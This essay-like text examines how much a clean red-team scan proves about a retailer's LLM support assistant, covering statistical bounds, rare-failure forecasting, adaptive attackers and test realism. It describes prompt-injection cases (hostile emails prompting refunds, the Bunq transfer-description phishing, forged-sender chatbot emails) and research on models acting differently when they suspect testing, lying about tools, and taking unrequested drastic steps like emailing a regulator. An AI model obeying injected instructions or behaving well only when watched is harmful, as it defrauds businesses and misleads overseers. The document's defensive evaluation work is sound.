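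For many attacks that is probably too cautious. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, with no jailbreak tricks, and estimated how likely each version was to get a harmful reply. Rewording could shift that probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for the open model Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.02% with the original wording to 45% with the worst rewording. Variants of the same seed can therefore give very different results, so it is worth running more than one.

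Adding more variants of each seed brings quickly diminishing returns, however. With ρ at 0.3, going from 20 to 200 variants of each of the 50 seeds increases the scan from 1,000 prompts to 10,000 but raises the effective number only from 149 to 165. A scan using 1,000 different seeds, with one prompt each, would have an effective number of 1,000. A scanner's advertised number of prompts is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence a clean result provides.

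Several replies to the same prompt may also not be independent. The retailer's earlier scan drew its 5,000 replies from only 200 seeds. If it had found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 0.06% if every reply counted as an independent trial and 1.5% if only the seeds did. Kaur finds an example in Anthropic's model card for an older model, Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful reply. For one of these four, about half of the sampled replies were harmful. Failures that cluster like this are not independent, and because Anthropic counted prompts rather than replies, readers can't calculate from the card how often a reply is harmful.

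Kaur counts an attack that unfolds over a conversation as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, each chosen in light of the last reply. If five such campaigns all failed, the upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds would be 45%. Those five campaigns might still be better evidence than a thousand fixed prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. If fixed prompts succeeded 0.1% of the time against unsafe systems and 0.05% of the time against safe ones, it would take about 4,400 failed attempts to cut the odds as much. But the 90% and 10% are invented, and a real team would have to measure them.

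The bound also assumes that the team did not tune the application to the prompts it counts. If the retailer's first scan finds failures and developers adjust the system prompt until those attacks stop working, a clean rescan shows only that the adjustment worked on those attacks. The retailer needs fresh prompts, ideally from seeds the developers have not seen, to sample what attackers might try.

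### An attacker who tries again

So far p has been an average over prompts, but each prompt has its own chance of working. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of working at least once in 100 tries.

Suppose ten of the scan's 1,000 prompts each work 1% of the time and the other 990 never work. The scanner has a 90% chance of finding nothing if it sends each prompt once, and still a 60% chance if it sends each one five times. The average success rate is only 0.01%, so the team's 0.3% bound is correct, and an attacker who picks prompts at random will need about 10,000 tries for one success. Repeating a randomly chosen prompt doesn't improve those odds. But once a prompt has worked, the attacker knows which one to repeat, and the next success takes about 100 tries rather than 10,000. If leaking one customer's address is enough to do the damage, even the first success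 matters.

Angell and colleagues measured how common such prompts are. They sent 313 harmful requests, again without jailbreaks, to five small open models. When each model gave its single most likely reply, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random replies to each request, it had produced at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Phi-4 the figure rose from 1% to 27%, and for Olmo 3 7B from 0.3% to 18%. With few replies per request, Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with over a thousand it responded harmfully to more. A team that used a quick scan to choose between the two could pick the wrong one for an application that attackers can query without limit.

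These figures may be somewhat too high. With 10,000 replies to each request, a judge that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of requests. But if the judge makes such errors about equally often on every model, they account for at most the 18% seen with Olmo, and most of Llama's 74% is real. The models are much smaller than those a retailer would probably rent, and few customers will ask the same thing 10,000 times, although a script could.

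Sampling a prompt a few times is enough to learn how a model usually responds, which is easier than finding rare failures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single replies from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict over 20 replies to the same prompt. A single reply gave the wrong verdict for about 7.5% of prompts, and three replies reduced that to 5%. But the majority verdict is still "safe" for a prompt that draws an unsafe reply once in 20 tries, and three replies are far too few to reliably find a prompt that does so once in a hundred.

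### Forecasts from the most dangerous prompts

A clean scan throws away information, since a prompt that would succeed once in 100 tries and one that would succeed once in a billion both count as failed attacks. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed to use the difference. The study, mostly by researchers at Anthropic, appeared in February 2025. It calls the chance that one fixed prompt produces a given behaviour when sent once the prompt's elicitation probability. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and users send each once, the chance of at least one bad reply is the aggregate risk:

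aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 5,000 prompts has a one in 5,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous. Usually the chances are very unequal, and a few prompts account for most of the risk. Forecasting the risk of a large deployment therefore requires estimating how dangerous the worst prompts will be in a much larger set than the team has tested.

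Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then plot the ten highest scores, each against the logarithm of the share of test prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, gives reasons to expect the points to lie roughly on a straight line. The researchers fit that line and extend it to rarer prompts.

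Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, one in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the single worst prompt has one of 10⁻⁴. Going from the one-in-100 level to the one-in-1,000 level multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that each further tenfold step in rarity does the same. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have an exponent of about −2.7, or a 0.2% chance of working, and the worst of 100,000 would have an exponent of about −1.8, or a 1.7% chance. So even if all 1,000 test prompts failed, the team would expect a usable jailbreak among the next 100,000.

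To test this, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. They then fitted the line to a small subset of the prompts and compared its forecast with the worst prompt in a much larger subset. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sizes. This is a respectable result for a quantity that can vary over many orders of magnitude.

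However, the average error over all sizes was a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, such as a particular statement of how to make chlorine gas, rather than the probability of any harmful reply. They did so because a program can compute the probability of an exact sentence from the model's internal probabilities in a single pass. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or more replies per prompt and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts held up there too, correctly predicting in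 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

All of these models date from 2024. The simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies, and the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts came from the same generator, so Jones and colleagues did not test whether a scan's prompts resemble real attacks. Their largest deployment was only about a thousand times the size of the test set. They expect the line to extend to larger deployments, but they could not check this.

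### What later studies found

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports the most direct later test. It used prompts that people had sent to chatbots, drawn from those marked as toxic in the public WildChat collection. The behaviour tested for was a reply that begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low. In one example, which Schwarzer and Niekum chose because its error was large, the forecast from a line fitted to 250 prompts missed the worst of another 2,050 by a factor of about 60.

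Chance alone doesn't explain errors that all go the same way. Schwarzer and Niekum show that random noise in the top scores usually makes the forecast too high, which fits with Jones and colleagues' finding that only a third of their forecasts were too low. A forecast comes out too low if the chances of success rise faster among the rarest prompts than the line does, or if the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt that deployment contains. The second problem can occur even when the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Suppose one attack in 5,000 on the retailer's assistant is in a language in which its safeguards hardly work. A scan of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of these, in which case its ten most dangerous prompts will all be of other kinds. The live assistant will receive one such attack a month on average, and a line fitted to the other prompts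 can't predict the result.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested only one behaviour, so their result doesn't show that the forecasts usually fail. But they used real prompts, whereas Jones and colleagues used generated ones, and prompts written by one model to one template are probably more regular than those people send. A low forecast is therefore weak support for release, while a high one is more useful because it gives the team warning of a jailbreak that the scan has not yet recorded.

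Angell and colleagues split 7,725 reworded requests at random, estimated the probability of a harmful reply for 30% of them, and accurately predicted the worst case in the other 70%. This was an easier task, because the larger part was only about twice the size of the smaller and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both. Their more important contribution is a way to estimate the probability of any reply that a judge would call harmful, rather than of one fixed sentence, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition needs. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful replies more often, then weight each harmful reply by how likely the unaltered model was to produce it.

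Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use the same principle in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, but they change the model's weights. For single fixed prompts, they estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion and checked them against independently computed values. They used GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and in the setting that was easiest to check, the event was the appearance of particular tokens rather than a harmful act. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet doesn't have.

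*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviours using only prompts and replies. The method sends a batch of prompts, keeps a fixed share with the most extreme replies, searches near those for prompts that produce more extreme ones, and repeats. Multiplying the shares gives the probability, so three rounds that each keep a tenth reach events of one in 1,000. It worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations, but the behaviour tested on those two models was excessively long replies. Because replies vary in length by degrees, the search can move towards longer ones step by step. It has much less to guide it when an assistant either prints a stranger's address or refuses. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues state that the probabilities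 are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

The practical option for the retailer is to repeat selected prompts. Jones and colleagues point out that only the highest elicitation probabilities affect the forecast, so a team can stop sampling prompts that show no sign of working. The retailer could pick the 20 prompts whose replies came closest to a violation and collect 1,000 replies to each, for 20,000 requests in total. That would almost certainly expose any of the 20 that works 1% of the time, with a 63% chance of exposing one that works once in 1,000.

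## Whether the scan's inputs resemble those of attackers and ordinary users

The bound after a clean scan holds only if messages sent after release resemble the scan's prompts. Neither attackers' nor ordinary customers' messages fit this assumption well, because attackers adapt their wording to what works on the particular assistant and ordinary customers aren't trying to attack it.

### Attackers who read the replies

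The prompts in a fixed list were written before the retailer's assistant existed, so they can't change in response to its replies, whereas an adaptive attacker uses each reply to choose the next prompt. Suppose a stranger asks for the delivery address of a neighbour's sofa. The assistant refuses, explaining that the name on the order doesn't match the name on the account, so the stranger learns that it compares names. He then says the sofa is a gift for him, and the assistant asks for the order number, which tells him what it might accept as proof. A scan would count both exchanges as failed attacks, even though they gave the stranger information he can use in his next attempt.

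A fixed list therefore measures how often its prompts succeed, while the retailer needs to know whether an attacker who keeps adjusting their prompts will eventually get through. Because such an attacker can also send every prompt on the list, a failed scan is reliable evidence that the application is vulnerable. A pass is much weaker evidence that it is safe, since the list doesn't limit what else the attacker could find.

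Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that adaptive attackers could defeat all 12 published defences they examined, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. In a smaller comparison in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), several defences against prompt injection had low attack success rates on 420 cases with fixed attacks, but rates of up to 50% when the attacks were tailored to the defence. This comparison probably overstates the gap, because the tailored attacks were tested on 40 cases drawn from the vulnerable ones, and the model was a small open one. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) also concludes that fixed, single-message tests substantially overestimate real-world robustness, but part of its evidence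 appears to be the result from Nasr and colleagues, so it is not a separate confirmation.

These results concern defences meant to make a model refuse requests or to filter its messages. They don't show that a patient attacker can defeat every application. If the retailer's order tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders, no wording will extract the neighbour's address, because the model never receives it.

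Some scanners do more than send a fixed list of prompts. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes red-teaming that expanded 808 seed prompts into about 15,000 attacks using eight strategies. Most of the strategies add to the seed or rearrange it. The most advanced one uses a second language model as the attacker, which writes each message after seeing the last reply and can continue for up to 20 turns. The researchers ran this test separately from their standard benchmarks, which they describe as measuring "known, published attacks". Microsoft's multi-turn strategies have a similar aim. Passing a test whose attacks adapt to replies is better evidence than passing a fixed list, so the retailer should find out how many of its scan's 1,000 prompts were of each kind. Even adaptive attacks imitate a human attacker only partly, because the model stops when its turns run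 out, while a person can return the next week with a different account.

Some developers bring in people for this reason. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a company that releases open models, includes outside red teaming and a public bug bounty alongside the company's own human and automated tests. A bug bounty pays strangers for successful attacks, so it attracts people who will keep adjusting their attacks.

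### How a team uses up its test prompts

The retailer's scan may stop resembling real attacks once the team uses its results to patch the application. Suppose the scan sends 1,000 different prompts once each and 40 succeed. A developer then adds a filter that rejects only messages identical to one of those 40. The rescan records no successes in 1,000 attempts, which by the usual calculation would put the attack success rate below 0.3%.

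But the developer has changed only how the application treats 40 exact texts. The model, its instructions and its tools are unchanged, so new prompts of the same kind will still succeed about 4% of the time. At 5,000 hostile attempts a month, that is about 200 successes, although the clean rescan seems to rule out more than 15. The rescan would have come back clean no matter how many other attacks work.

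Few developers would make such a crude repair, but subtler ones can have part of the same effect. If 25 of the 40 successful prompts were spelled backwards, the developer might tell the assistant to ignore reversed text. This would also stop reversed prompts that were not in the scan, but it would not stop messages with the vowels missing. The rescan won't reveal that gap unless it includes such messages.

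Held-back prompts show whether a repair also stops attacks the developer hasn't seen. Suppose the team sets aside 300 of its 1,000 prompts before the first scan and runs the other 700. About 28 succeed, the developer blocks those 28 texts, and all 700 fail when rerun. The team then runs the 300 held-back prompts, and about 12 succeed. If the true success rate is still 4%, the chance that all 300 fail is about 1 in 200,000, so the held-back set is almost certain to reveal that the repair doesn't stop other attacks. If the developer had instead changed the order tool so that it could not fetch other customers' records, attacks aimed at those records would have failed in both sets.

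Splitting the prompts loosens the upper bound, because a clean result on 300 gives 1% instead of 0.3%. The team should hold back whole seeds, because if variants of one seed end up on both sides, a repair aimed at that seed will look general when it isn't. It should hold back disguises too. With eight strategies, as in the LLMON tests, a team could develop its repairs against seven and keep the eighth for the final test.

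*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) separates tuning from scoring in the same way, though from the attacker's side. An attacking model refined each attack on 20 test items, and the researchers then measured the best attack on 60 different items. Scoring it on the original 20 might have overstated its success rate. A team that repairs an application similarly risks overestimating a repair if it tests the repair only on the inputs used to develop it.

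Held-back prompts also become less useful with repeated use. Once developers have read the 12 successes and fixed them, those prompts belong with the 700. Reuse weakens the test even if nobody reads the prompts. If the team tries ten repairs, each of which leaves a 1% failure rate but on different prompts, each repair has about a 5% chance of passing the 300 cleanly. The chance that at least one passes is about 40%, and the team would naturally release that one. The team therefore needs either a new held-back set for each serious decision or a record of how many times it has used the old one.

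The model the retailer rents may have been trained to refuse garak's prompts before the retailer's first scan, because garak is public and the company that trained the model could download them. In that case, holding back some of garak's prompts doesn't help, since those were public too. Newly added probes help somewhat, but prompts about sofas and refunds that the retailer's own staff write and keep private help more.

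### Attackers who copy

A defender of the scan can object that few people who attack a furniture shop's assistant are researchers with time to spare. Many will paste in a jailbreak they found online and give up when it fails. A list of published attacks is a fair sample of what these people try. Even the filter with 40 blocked texts is of some use, because it stops anyone who copies one of them exactly.

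Nasr and colleagues concede that filters have practical value because they block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. But this remark about filters doesn't establish how many attackers are unsophisticated, and reliable figures on how many real attackers reuse public prompts are hard to find. The share probably depends on the target. An attacker has little to gain from spending a week on an assistant that reveals only delivery dates, but more to gain from one that issues refunds.

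Suppose, in the scan's favour, that 95% of the retailer's 5,000 monthly attempts copy public attacks and that none of these work, as the scan indicated. The other 250 come from people who adapt their attacks. If 4% of those attempts succeed, the retailer has ten successful attacks a month. The overall success rate is 0.2%, within the 0.3% bound from the clean scan, but all ten successes come from people whose behaviour the scan did not imitate and who are the most likely to have a use for what they obtain.

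Copying can make a single discovery more damaging. If one of those ten attackers posts a working prompt on a forum and people try it 1,000 times next month, a 50% success rate means 500 successful attacks. A scan run in June cannot include a prompt that somebody invents in July, so the objection supports repeating the scan every week with the latest public attacks more than it supports releasing the assistant because it passed once.

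### What ordinary customers send

Most messages to the retailer's assistant will come from people who want to know where their sofa is. Suppose it receives 500,000 messages a month, of which the 5,000 attacks make up 1%. If h is the share of hostile messages, a the failure rate on those and b the failure rate on ordinary messages, then

failure rate in production = h × a + (1 − h) × b

If the application fails on 0.3% of attacks, the highest rate compatible with the clean scan, and on 0.1% of ordinary messages, then 5,000 attacks a month would cause 15 failures and 495,000 ordinary messages would cause 495. Halving the failure rate on attacks would prevent about seven of those 510 failures. The scan estimates the failure rate on attacks but not on ordinary messages.

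An assistant that resists attacks may still mishandle easy messages from ordinary users. A customer named Smith might ask about "my order from last week" and receive the details of another Smith's order. The scan tests for this kind of leak, but it uses hostile prompts that don't resemble Smith's request, so an assistant could refuse all of them and still reveal the other customer's order. Each such leak may do less damage than a successful attack, since most customers who see a stranger's address will do nothing with it, but there could be many more of these leaks.

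Williams and colleagues tested a method they call deployment simulation, which estimates b for a new model. They took conversations with an OpenAI model already in use, removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next reply. A language-model judge checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false claims about using a tool, and the researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast for the new model. After release, they ran the same judge on the new model's real conversations and compared the two rates.

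The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes. The other forecasts were retrospective. The researchers compared their method with one that used OpenAI's "challenging prompts". These are also real user messages, but they are an adversarial test because OpenAI selected them for having made earlier models misbehave.

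The simplest way to compare the methods is to check whether each correctly predicted if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common with the new model. The rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in only 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the adversarially chosen prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 27 cases that allow the comparison, including those in which the rate hardly changed, deployment simulation was right in 20 and the adversarial prompts in 16.

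Three of the adversarial prompts' six errors concern extremist content. In these cases the prompts drew no extremist content from any of the four models, which is the closest thing in the study to a passed scan. The prompts therefore indicated no change from one release to the next, and Williams and colleagues counted that as a wrong forecast each time. In real use, the rate rose about 18-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, from 0.1 to 2 per 100,000 replies. That is still very rare, and an ordinary set of test prompts could easily miss it. Without the three extremism cases, deployment simulation would be right in nine cases out of ten and the adversarial prompts in seven, so part of deployment simulation's advantage comes from cases where the adversarial test found no extremist content and so could not detect a change.

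Deployment simulation also forecasts how often incidents will occur, which an attack success rate cannot do unless we also assume how many messages are hostile. Across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The table shows five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, chosen to include both accurate and inaccurate ones, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

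| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, and it predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate when the rate actually rose. Assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have given an estimate that was too low by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

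In 11 of the 20 categories, deployment simulation came closer to the actual rate than the naive assumption that nothing would change, but it was no better overall on the statistical score the researchers had chosen in advance, because many rates barely moved between the two models. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. It is therefore most useful when behaviour changes, but a team cannot know beforehand whether it will.

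The comparison with adversarial prompts also became less favourable to deployment simulation after the researchers corrected a mistake in their calculation, which improved the forecasts from those prompts. Deployment simulation still predicted the rates more accurately in six of nine categories, but the researchers no longer present this result as confirmed because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. They also corrected a copying error that had made their method look better relative to the naive assumption. Both corrections went against the result OpenAI would have preferred, which is some reason to trust the rest.

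The largest errors came mostly from differences between the test set-up and the live product, such as tools that behaved differently. If the test had copied the live system perfectly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Conversations from users of an earlier model were therefore a fairly good substitute for the ones that followed.

The retailer cannot copy this method directly, because an application that has never been live has no past conversations. It also cannot make the naive assumption, because it has no earlier rate. However, the messages that customers have sent to its human staff may be a close substitute. Even a partial match seems useful. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's recent conversations with older public ones from the WildChat collection, the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Using the public conversations,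 they still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 64% of cases.

Several features of the study limit what it shows about the retailer's case. OpenAI studied its own models and used its own judge to score both the forecast and the outcome, so anything the judge missed would be absent from both. The data exclude ChatGPT Enterprise and everything that arrived through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach a model and that the retailer's assistant would probably use too. The adversarial prompts came from OpenAI's own collection, not a commercial scanner, so garak or Microsoft's tool might do better or worse than the 54%. The study also compared successive models in an established product, where a team can ask what has changed. A team scanning before a first release has to show that the rate itself is acceptable, which is harder.

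Deployment simulation cannot replace adversarial testing either. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million, and recommend adversarial tests for such cases. If few of the retailer's past customers tried to trick its staff, replaying their messages will reveal little about people who do.

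### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Unrealistic inputs may also reveal to a model that it is being tested. If the model behaves better as a result, it will pass more easily than it should. Recognising a test in this way is called evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's conversations to a separate copy of the same model and asked whether each was a test or real use. The copy classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from production. It seems to have relied mainly on obvious signs in the format, such as exam-style questions. It classified transcripts from deployment simulation as tests at a rate close to that for production.

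These percentages show what a model can work out when asked, not whether it noticed during the test that it was being tested. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 1.2% of one group of tests for misbehaviour and 26.8% of another. The researchers detected no such reasoning in tests of ability, and the figure in production was 0.018%. None of the tests was a scan of hostile prompts, though a long series of requests for other people's addresses, some of them spelled backwards, would probably be no harder to recognise as a test.

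A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Only acting on it can make the test misleading, and whether it does depends on what prompted the recognition. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, distinguish two causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. A model may suspect a test because of the task it has been given or because of the environment, such as users who don't sound real or tools that return odd results.

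A scan's result may still be accurate when the task itself makes the model suspect a test. Suppose the retailer's assistant receives a request, written in reversed letters, for a stranger's address, suspects a test and refuses. If a real attacker sends the same message after release, it will look just as much like a test, and the assistant will refuse again. The scan will have predicted this behaviour correctly, even though the assistant mistook a real attack for a test. As Souly and colleagues point out, this argument works only if the same tasks occur in the test and in deployment. Suspicion that comes from the environment is a bigger problem. If the assistant refuses because the database holds six invented orders or because a mock tool returns an obviously fake email, the reason for refusing disappears on release day.

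Souly and colleagues' experiment shows that the task can make a transcript look like a test even when the setting is realistic. They built a realistic simulated workplace for coding agents. When they filled it with ordinary tasks taken from real work, the models could hardly tell the simulation from real use. The best model was right 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When the same workplace gave models a chance to sabotage safety research, they still found the transcripts more test-like than real ones. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a study of open models, likewise found that recognition depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. This is mildly reassuring about scans, since an attack that is implausible in the scan will also be implausible in production.

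Models seem to vary in whether they act differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It cites work by Aranguri and Bloom in which models that mentioned a test tended to behave more safely. In the same work, this awareness caused one model, Kimi K2.5, to refuse more often on a safety benchmark. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a November 2025 talk, describes an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. But according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), an earlier experiment of this type found effects that differed between models in both direction and size.

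A model's compliance may also depend on whether it treats a request as a test of ability or of safety. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compared replies in which models mentioned a test. Models complied about 32 percentage points more often when they identified it as a test of ability than when they identified it as a test of safety. Yet when the researchers inserted such remarks into the models' reasoning, the effect was mostly the reverse. All six remarks about safety testing raised compliance, by between 1 and 13 points, and four of the five about ability lowered it. So the 32-point difference probably reflects the requests that prompt each kind of remark, and does not show that the remark itself changes the model's behaviour. The retailer therefore cannot correct its attack success rate for evaluation awareness, because neither the size nor the direction of the correction is known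 for its model.

Realistic inputs matter even if models never change their behaviour for a test. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used a language model to revise each step of a simulated test until it looked more like real use. The revision raised the share of comparisons in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the test more realistic than a real conversation from 10% to 26%. Worrying behaviour then became more common in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but less common in GPT-5.5. If the models had been behaving well mainly because they recognised the test, worrying behaviour should have become more common in all four. Ahlqvist and colleagues write that current models "rarely appear to game the evaluations".

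They attribute the changes to the kinds of situations in the revised tests. In the original tests, the harm was usually explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the revised ones, the harm was part of routine work or emerged gradually after a friendly exchange, and the model often went along with it, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5's failures in the original tests were mostly drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the revised tests no longer provoked them.

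The seed prompts in a scan also usually make the harmful aim obvious. The retailer's scan might include a direct request for another customer's address, which the application refuses. A more realistic test would start with a complaint about a scratched table leg, move to ten minutes of conversation about replacement parts, and end with a request to send the parts to the new address on "our other order", when that order belongs to the user's former partner.

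## Differences between the tested prototype and the live system

Even with perfectly realistic inputs, a scan tests only one configuration of the system. For the retailer's assistant, that configuration includes the model version, the system prompt, the documents, the tools and their permissions, the filters, the users' identities and the languages they write in. A pass applies to the live assistant only if the team releases the same configuration, or if none of the differences can raise the risk.

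Some differences are unavoidable, because the point of a prototype is to let people test without real customers or real money.

| Part of the configuration | Usual change on the way to production | What no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The team switches to a newer or cheaper model | All results, because the model writes every reply |
| System prompt | Staff add rules about refunds, tone and exceptions | Results that depended on the model's refusals |
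| Documents | Real orders, emails and reviews replace invented ones | Results on data leaks and prompt injection |
| Tools | Working software replaces mock tools | Results on prohibited actions and prompt injection |
| Permissions | The assistant gains access to customer records and payments | Estimates of the damage a successful attack can do |
| Filters | Developers loosen them after complaints, or add an entrance that bypasses them | Results for attacks that the filters stopped |
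| User identities | Thousands of strangers replace a few colleagues | Results on one person's access to another's data |
| Languages | Customers write in languages that the scan left out | Any claim that goes beyond the tested languages |

Testers can easily overlook that filters may protect one input to an application and not another. In March 2026, researchers at Rein Security examined a large retailer's live shopping assistant. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, an attacker could send instructions through both the chat window and the app's search field, but the search field had weaker filtering. A scan of the chat window alone would have missed this weakness. Rein Security did not name the retailer and uses the case to argue that such filters are insufficient, so the finding needs independent confirmation.

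In the prototype, all five colleagues are who they claim to be, but not everyone who contacts a live shop is. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire earned over $50,000 in bug bounties by testing customer-service chatbots without an automated scanner. Some chatbots would email a copy of the conversation without properly checking who had asked for it. De Ceukelaire could forge the sender's address on a message to pose as a genuine customer and get the company's own mailbox to send a phishing email to somebody else. A scan that uses a single test account can't show whether the application tells customers apart.

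A new language can affect the judge as well as the assistant. A judge that recognises refusals only by English phrases such as "Sorry" will count every refusal in Polish as a successful attack, so the team will need a different judge to get meaningful results.

### How the support assistant changes

The retailer's scan sends 1,000 prompts to the prototype, which uses invented orders and a test ledger, and records no successful attacks. Some prompts demand refunds for sofas that were never ordered. To prepare for launch, the team then connects the support mailbox, so that the assistant can read customers' emails, and replaces the test ledger with the payment system, where the assistant may refund up to $100 without approval.

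The mailbox gives prompt injection a way in. Suppose a man writes to the shop about a late delivery and adds a line that tells the assistant to refund $100 on his order, although the shop owes him nothing. When the application next retrieves his email, the model may follow his line and request the refund, and the payment software then sends the money. For one hostile email,

chance of a wrongful refund = P(assistant reads it) × P(model follows it once read) × P(refund goes out once requested)

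The prototype could not read a hostile email because it had no mailbox, and it could not pay out money because it used a test ledger. A wrongful refund was therefore impossible however readily the model follows instructions in emails, so the clean scan put no upper limit on how often it would follow them. If the live shop receives 500 hostile emails a month, the assistant reads them all, and the payment system accepts 90% of its refund requests, the scan result is consistent with anywhere from 0 to 450 wrongful refunds a month.

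A better scan would have narrowed this range. If the retailer had planted 200 independent attacks in test emails, as Microsoft's scanner can, and none had worked, the usual calculation would put the model's chance of following one below 1.5%, and wrongful refunds below seven a month. These limits apply to the live assistant only if the model and system prompt stay the same and real attackers write emails like the planted ones.

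The cost of each wrongful refund depends on the assistant's permissions. With the $100 cap, seven of them cost at most $700. Without it, each might return the full price of a $2,000 sofa, for a total of $14,000.

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attack of this kind on the assistant of Bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent €0.02 to a customer's account and put instructions to the assistant in the description of the transfer. When the customer asked for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could be made to show a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. Vissers and Van hamme work for a company that sells security for AI agents, and the attack was a demonstration rather than a theft. Still, few developers would expect a payment description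 to contain instructions from a stranger. For the retailer, fields such as delivery notes and reasons for a return could carry instructions in the same way.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

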